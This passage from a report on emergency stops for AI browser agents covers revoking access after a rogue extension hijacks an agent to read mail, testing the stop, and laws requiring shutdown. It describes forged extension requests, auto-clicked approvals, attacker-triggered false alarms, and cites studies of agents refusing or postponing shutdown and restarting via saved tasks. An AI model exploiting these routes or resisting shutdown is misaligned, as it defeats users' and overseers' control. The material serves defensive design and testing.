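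The stop therefore has to cover the account as well as the browser. When the user presses stop, the provider should refuse new tasks from every device on the account, end running tasks, and disconnect paired devices until the user approves them again. The stop number described earlier can do part of this if it belongs to the account and each device checks it before acting. A device that can't reach the provider to check should refuse tasks from elsewhere.

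Until a provider offers such a stop, the responder has to go from device to device. Dispatch needs the desktop app open and the computer awake, so quitting the app or putting the computer to sleep interrupts it. The user can then turn off Dispatch and sign out of the Claude account on every computer and phone. The Hacker News found that Anthropic's help page advised users to know how to disconnect Dispatch quickly but didn't explain how, so a company that allows such features should write its own instructions.

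If the desktop agent has run an unknown command, revoking accounts is not enough, because a program the attacker installed can keep copying files from the disk after every cookie and token has expired. The security team should disconnect that computer from the network and investigate it as it would any other infected machine.

### Removing the extension

A person at the computer can disable an extension in the browser's settings within seconds. Once they also close or reload the open pages, the extension can no longer copy mail directly. At first, disabling the extension is better than deleting it, since investigators may need its identifier, version and code. They should also check the user's other browser profiles and computers, especially if the browser syncs extensions between them.

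A company can block the extension in all the browsers it manages. *Managing Extensions via Chrome Enterprise Core* (Rafa, 2026) explains that Chrome's blocklist disables copies already in use and prevents new installations. Chrome's usage report shows how many people have each extension, which helps the team find other victims.

Google says new settings typically take effect within minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone. They apply only to browsers the company has enrolled and to people signed in with managed accounts, so they would not remove the extension from the home computer in the example above.

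A blocklist identifies extensions one at a time, so if an attacker publishes the same code under a new identifier, as the AiFrame operators did, the new copy gets through until the team blocks it too. Rafa recommends blocking all extensions by default and allowing only approved ones, which stops the renamed copy. If an approved extension turns malicious, the team has to withdraw the approval and wait for the change to spread.

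Chrome's site restrictions can keep both a rogue extension and the agent's own extension out of the mail site while the user stays signed in. Blocking extensions from the agent's control page would protect that page from injected scripts, but the agent's extension may need access to the page to work. A company should set up these restrictions before an attack, because a new restriction can take as long to reach browsers as any other setting.

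Removing an extension from the Chrome Web Store prevents new installations but may leave it running for people who already have it. Google's *Set app and extension policies* says that, by default, Chrome still allows extensions that have been unpublished. Administrators can disable them, but this setting does not cover extensions that the company has force-installed or pinned to one version, or those that came from outside the store.

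Google can also remotely disable an extension that it classifies as malware. Its policy guide gives no timeframe for this or for removal from the store. A responder should report the extension to Google, but the response plan shouldn't depend on either measure.

Google has a new reason to act on such reports. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced on 1 July that the store would prohibit extensions "designed to circumvent safety guardrails, usage restrictions, or other protective measures" of AI services. Google began enforcing the rule on 1 August 2026.

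The rule covers circumventing protective measures, not all manipulation of AI assistants. An extension that clicks "Allow" in the user's place clearly violates it. The rule applies less clearly to an extension that sends a forged request to an agent that never checks who sent it, because there may be no measure to circumvent. Google could still act under its older ban on spyware and malicious scripts, or under another July change, which lets extensions collect only the data their stated purpose strictly requires. None of these rules sets a deadline for removing an extension from people's browsers.

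### From the first second to the first day

This timeline assumes that a company's staff start every measure as soon as the local stop takes effect, and that someone is at the affected computer. If they start a measure later, it takes effect later by the same amount. The Google and Microsoft times are the documented or measured ones given above.

| Time after the local stop | What has stopped by then | What may still continue |
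|---|---|---|
| 1 second | The agent's new reads in this browser, and the release of text it had already collected | The extension's own reading, cloud sessions that have not confirmed the stop, and agents on other computers |
| 1 minute | The extension in this browser, desktop agents that someone has quit, and usually SharePoint and Teams access under CAE | Access to Gmail and Exchange from elsewhere, and the extension on other computers |
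| 5 minutes | Exchange access under CAE, going by ERNW's tests | Slower CAE revocations, Gmail sessions and ordinary Microsoft tokens |
| 15 minutes | The remaining CAE access, by Microsoft's upper figure | Gmail sessions, ordinary Microsoft tokens and apps with their own cookies |
| 1 hour | Current Gmail sessions | Some ordinary Microsoft tokens and apps with their own cookies |
| 90 minutes | Ordinary Microsoft access tokens | Apps with their own cookies, and the extension in browsers that have not received the new policy |
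| 24 hours | The extension in managed browsers, and access that depended on a changed Entra policy or group | The extension in unmanaged browsers, app sessions that nobody has ended, and any program the attacker installed |

For most of the first hour, the local stop may be the only thing keeping the agent out of a Gmail account. So it should stay on until someone has confirmed that the old sessions no longer work, even if the user has already removed the extension and wants to use the agent again.

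## Testing the switch and restarting safely

Because so much depends on the local stop, its owner needs evidence beforehand that it works. A builder or outside auditor can test it by filling a test mailbox with marked messages, having the agent read them, triggering the stop and counting how many leak afterwards.

### Setting up the test

The tester creates a new browser profile and a mail account with about 200 invented messages, each marked with its own random string that is easy to search for. A model may leave the string out of a summary, so each message should also contain an invented fact that a summary would keep, such as a supplier's name and an order number.

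A small, harmless test extension gives the agent a fixed request, such as summarising the latest 20 messages, and records the time. It doesn't need a real security flaw, because the builder can add a test-only channel that delivers the request labelled as coming from an outside extension. The label lets the test cover detection too. An auditor without such a channel can type the request into the agent's panel, but can then time only what happens after the trigger. For a browser with a built-in panel, a second script should send read commands straight to the browser at 20 per second, because an attacker may bypass the model.

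The accuracy of the count depends on where the tester takes it. Text leaves the agent in requests to the provider and in the final answer, so the builder should log markers at both points. An auditor without the source code can check the conversation record in the provider's account, the inbox of the outside address, and the network traffic, if a company proxy decrypts it. A text search won't find a marker in an image, so any screenshot of the mail tab that leaves the agent after the stop should count as a failure.

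Before the real trials, the tester should run the task with the stop disconnected. All 20 markers should appear in the log. If some are missing, the log is incomplete, and a later count of zero is weak evidence that the stop worked. Khan used a similar check, first confirming that the operating system refused a forbidden write, so that a computer with the protection switched off couldn't produce a false pass. Zhu and Wang tested their record checker with 44 falsified records whose checksums still matched, and it rejected all of them.

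### Running a trial

1. Reset the browser profile, the mailbox and the agent's saved memory.
2. Write down what counts as a failure: any marked text that leaves at either point after the gate has closed.
3. Start the task from the test extension.
4. Trigger the stop at a moment chosen in advance.
5. Leave everything running for longer than the agent's longest retry timer.
6. Count the markers released before and after the stop.
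7. Clear the alarm, start a harmless new task and count again, in case a late result from the old task gets through.

The timing of the stop matters because the agent is doing different work at different points. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents accept shutdown requests, sets the timing as a position between 0 and 1 in a recorded conversation. The agent can then stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the sender's signature checked. Those tests measure a model's obedience, so their results don't apply to a gate, but a tester can use the same positions to time stops. Some trials should trigger the switch at random positions, and others at awkward moments, such as just before the first read, while the mailbox is half loaded, or as the agent is about to send an email.

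Each trial needs five timestamps: when the command arrives, when the detector reacts, when a person or program decides to stop, when the gate closes, and when the last marked text leaves. The gaps between them are, in order, the detection, decision, delivery and draining times. The draining time is zero if nothing leaves after the gate closes. All the timestamps should come from one computer's clock if possible, because a half-second difference between two clocks would hide a delivery time of 20 milliseconds. If a person makes the decision, they shouldn't know in advance when the alarm will come.

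The report should give the median, the 99th percentile and the worst case for each stage and for the total. These invented results from 300 trials with an automatic trigger show why the median isn't enough:

| Stage | Median | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.15 s | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Decision by a fixed rule | under 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
| Delivery | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | 6.0 s |
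| Draining | 0 s | 0 s | 1.2 s |
| Total for each trial | 0.18 s | 0.8 s | 6.3 s |

This switch usually prevents the agent's first read if that read comes after 5 seconds, but the slowest stop came too late. The 1.2 seconds of draining also means that text left after the gate had closed in at least one trial, which is a failure however short the delay. The tester has to add up the stages within each trial before calculating percentiles, because the slowest detection and the slowest delivery rarely happen in the same trial.

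A real stop should produce the same measurements. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of agents that records when each revocation was made, how long it took to spread, what the agents did before it took effect, and what remains exposed. If the delay exceeds a declared limit, people take over the incident.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the switch fails in a share p of all stops. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

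**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 300 trials, p is 0.99%, so a switch that fails once in every hundred stops could still pass. When a trial finds no side effects, medical researchers handle the same problem with a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule's upper limit as 3/n for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* favours a full formula because it also works for other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces 0.05 with 0.01.

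| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |

If a company has to stop 200 agents at once, a 1% failure rate leaves about two mailboxes that agents can still read. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the tester has to restart the count because the earlier successes came from a different version of the switch.

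The same 300 trials also put a limit on stopping time. There is about a 95% chance that the slowest trial took longer than the true 99th percentile. A cautious auditor therefore compares the time budget with the slowest trial rather than the measured 99th percentile, which depends on only a few slow trials.

These calculations apply only if the trials resemble the stops needed in real use. If a fault appears only when the network drops, 3,000 trials on a working network will miss it. Spreading 300 trials over six conditions leaves 50 for each, and 50 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 5.8% under that condition. To claim a failure rate of at most 1% under every condition, the tester needs 300 clean trials of each, or 1,800 in total. At two minutes per trial, that takes 60 hours on one computer, so the test should run automatically.

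### Conditions for repeating the test

| Condition | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel tabs | Have the agent read mail, a document and a calendar at the same time | No tab releases text after the stop |
| Autonomous mode | Turn off approvals | The stop works without an approval prompt |
| Sleeping extension process | Leave the extension idle until Chrome shuts down its background script, then press stop and send a late tool call | The script wakes, records the stop and refuses the call |
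| Lost network | Disconnect just before pressing stop, then reconnect | Local reads stop at once, the cloud session shows as unconfirmed, and calls that arrive later fail |
| Frozen browser | Overload the computer until windows stop responding | The stop takes effect before any waiting read |
| Restart in mid-stop | End the browser process just after pressing stop, then reopen it | The agent stays off |

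If the browser freezes and the stop command is waiting in the same queue as the reads, the software carries out every read ahead of it first. The stop command therefore needs its own path to the gate, or the gate has to check for a waiting stop command before each read. If the toolbar doesn't respond, the user can still close the browser through the operating system, and the tester should also time how long this takes.

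The restart test checks whether the old stop number comes back if a crash happens before the extension has saved the new one. The safest rule is to treat every unexpected shutdown as a stop and keep the agent off until the user turns it back on.

### When an attacker sets off the switch

A rogue extension might trigger the switch on purpose to make the agent useless, or to annoy the user into turning the protection off. If each false alarm pauses the agent for 10 seconds, one alarm per minute takes up a sixth of its working time.

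Older emergency stops are also open to misuse. Perez points out that anyone near an escalator can press its stop button, and that an unnecessary stop can itself injure riders. Railways punish people who pull the alarm without good reason, but a fine is unlikely to deter whoever runs a rogue extension. Perez concludes that a stop command to an AI agent needs proof of who sent it, checked independently of the agent. For a browser, a real click on the toolbar is enough proof from the user, while an order from a company's security team should carry a signature.

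Signatures can't prevent an attacker from deliberately setting off a detector. The attacker can use an extension to forge a click, knowing that the agent will refuse it and may raise an alarm. The software should refuse the click but let a task continue if it can trace that task to the user's own panel. It may not be able to identify the extension responsible, because scripts from different extensions can look alike on a shared page, but it can list the extensions with access to that page.

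After perhaps three unexplained alarms in an hour, the agent should stay off until a person has reviewed the listed extensions. If later alarms were ignored instead, an attacker could trigger a few false ones and then start the real theft. Keeping the agent off means the attacker can disrupt it, but the attacker gets no mail and draws attention to the extension.

### Failing open or closed

A switch fails open if a fault lets the agent keep reading, and fails closed if the fault stops the agent. For example, a switch fails open if the agent must ask a server for permission but continues when it gets no answer.

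A server that is available 99.9% of the time is unreachable for about 10 minutes in a 160-hour working month. Failing closed loses those 10 minutes of the agent's work, while failing open leaves the mailbox unprotected during them. If the system fails open, a rogue extension that can block web requests may be able to cut off the server at will and leave the mailbox unprotected for as long as the attacker likes.

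*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes stopping actions with financial or regulatory consequences when the policy service is unreachable, while letting less critical ones continue. The list of withdrawn permissions has to be more reliably available than the policy service, or the list would become the new weak point.

An agent should stop reading mail during an outage, because nobody can undo a read. It could continue comparing prices on public sites, as long as it hadn't opened a private page in the same task. Otherwise it might pass private text to one of those sites.

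Failing closed can also leave work half done. If an agent moves a meeting by deleting the old entry and creating a new one, a stop between the two steps removes the meeting from the calendar. Letting the agent finish every action would weaken the stop, because the agent could still send an email it had started. The software should instead keep a list of unfinished actions where the agent can't change it, and show the list to the user. It should also keep any drafts the user wrote.

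### Agents that start again

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that saved instructions, scheduled tasks and changed settings can restart work after a shutdown. Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity, for example if another program starts a task when it stops receiving the agent's regular signal. The paper therefore calls for preventing agents from changing the records and the shutdown controls.

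If a browser agent starts reading data again after a restart, the most likely causes are ordinary features. A forged request might have told the agent to remember that the user wants a mail summary every morning. A browser that restores its tabs after a crash might reopen the agent's panel with the old task. To test for this, the tester plants such an instruction, stops the agent, restarts the browser and counts markers for at least a day.

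A time limit helps when the stop signal never reaches a sub-agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a main agent pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents, that each sub-agent stop itself after a fixed time, and that the platform limit how many can run at once. At one page every 3 seconds, a sub-agent that misses the signal can read at most 200 pages under a 10-minute limit, but without the limit it could continue until somebody found it.

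### Restarting the agent

The agent should stay off until every part of the stop is confirmed. Restarting it then takes six steps, ordered to preserve evidence and keep new credentials from reaching the attacker.

1. **Preserve the logs.** The responder copies them before resetting the browser or deleting the extension. A sudden power cut can damage logs, as Perez notes, so shutting down the computer is a poor first move. The copy should hold message identifiers, times and destinations. It doesn't need the text of the mail, which would create another copy of the stolen data.
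2. **Establish what the agent read.** The period to examine starts when the extension was installed or last updated, which may be weeks before the alarm. The mail service's own records may not help, because the user's and the agent's requests carry the same cookie. The responder therefore needs the agent's log of pages and tool calls. If the agent opened a message with a password or reset code, the user has to secure that account as well.
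3. **Remove the cause.** Besides the extension, this includes saved instructions, schedules and anything the agent installed. If the agent's maker hasn't fixed the flaw, another extension could use it, and the agent should stay off any browser that might contain one.
4. **Issue new credentials.** The AAM/5C model first raises the minimum version number that every checkpoint will accept, then issues new credentials under the new number and cancels everything tied to the old one. Finally, it uses sealed logs to re-examine the actions from the suspect period. If the new credentials came first, old ones would still work alongside them.
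5. **Have a person turn the agent back on.** *Safe AI Evaluation* leaves it to people to decide, from the findings, whether testing can safely resume. The control should be in the browser's own settings or an administrator's console, where neither the agent nor an extension can operate it. In a company, the security team should decide, because the affected employee may simply want the assistant back.
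6. **Begin with reduced access.** The agent might start with public pages only, then get the calendar, and get the mailbox last, with approval for each step and autonomous mode off. Before restoring full access, the team should repeat the stop test on the version now installed.

Perez describes a restart of this kind on a much larger scale. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass and restored access in stages until 1 July.

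### What the law requires

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of these apply to a running system: the EU's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four apply to a service or its use.

The EU rule is the closest to a kill switch. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the version of 27 July 2026, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must "come to a halt in a safe state", but the article sets no time limit for this, and Perez says the Act doesn't define a safe state.

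Article 14 doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended *Article 113* delays whole sections of the Act, including an organisation's duty under Article 26 to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk.

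Many browser agents may never come under Article 14. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit and education, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Summarising one's own mail doesn't obviously fall within these areas, but an employer using the same agent to screen job applicants might be covered. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly.

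| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must stop, or can order a stop | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker provides the control, and the user organisation's overseer operates it | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | The organisation using the system suspends its use | "Without undue delay" for notices, no figure for the stop |
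| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Any central government agency can request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | None |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March 2026 | Developers and providers act after a serious incident, and the authorities can require suspension | "Promptly" |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | The provider limits or stops the service after discovering a major security threat, and keeps records | None |
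| California, AI Transparency Act | In force since 2 August 2026 | The provider revokes the licence of a customer who removes the system's ability to label AI content | 96 hours |

None of these laws sets a limit in seconds. California's 96-hour limit applies to missing labels, and an agent reading one page every 3 seconds could read 115,200 pages in that time. EU authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system that presents a risk. Korea's emergency power wouldn't cover the theft of someone's emails unless it endangered a person's life or body. Perez also found no law that specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

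The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, would go further for the largest developers. It would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

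General legal duties may already require more than these AI laws. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an autonomous agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, because published incidents have made the harm foreseeable. They also propose a "legal kill switch", under which other parties agree to refuse an agent's revoked credentials even if the agent keeps running. For now, a buyer who wants a stop within a fixed number of seconds has to write that limit and the test for it into the contract.
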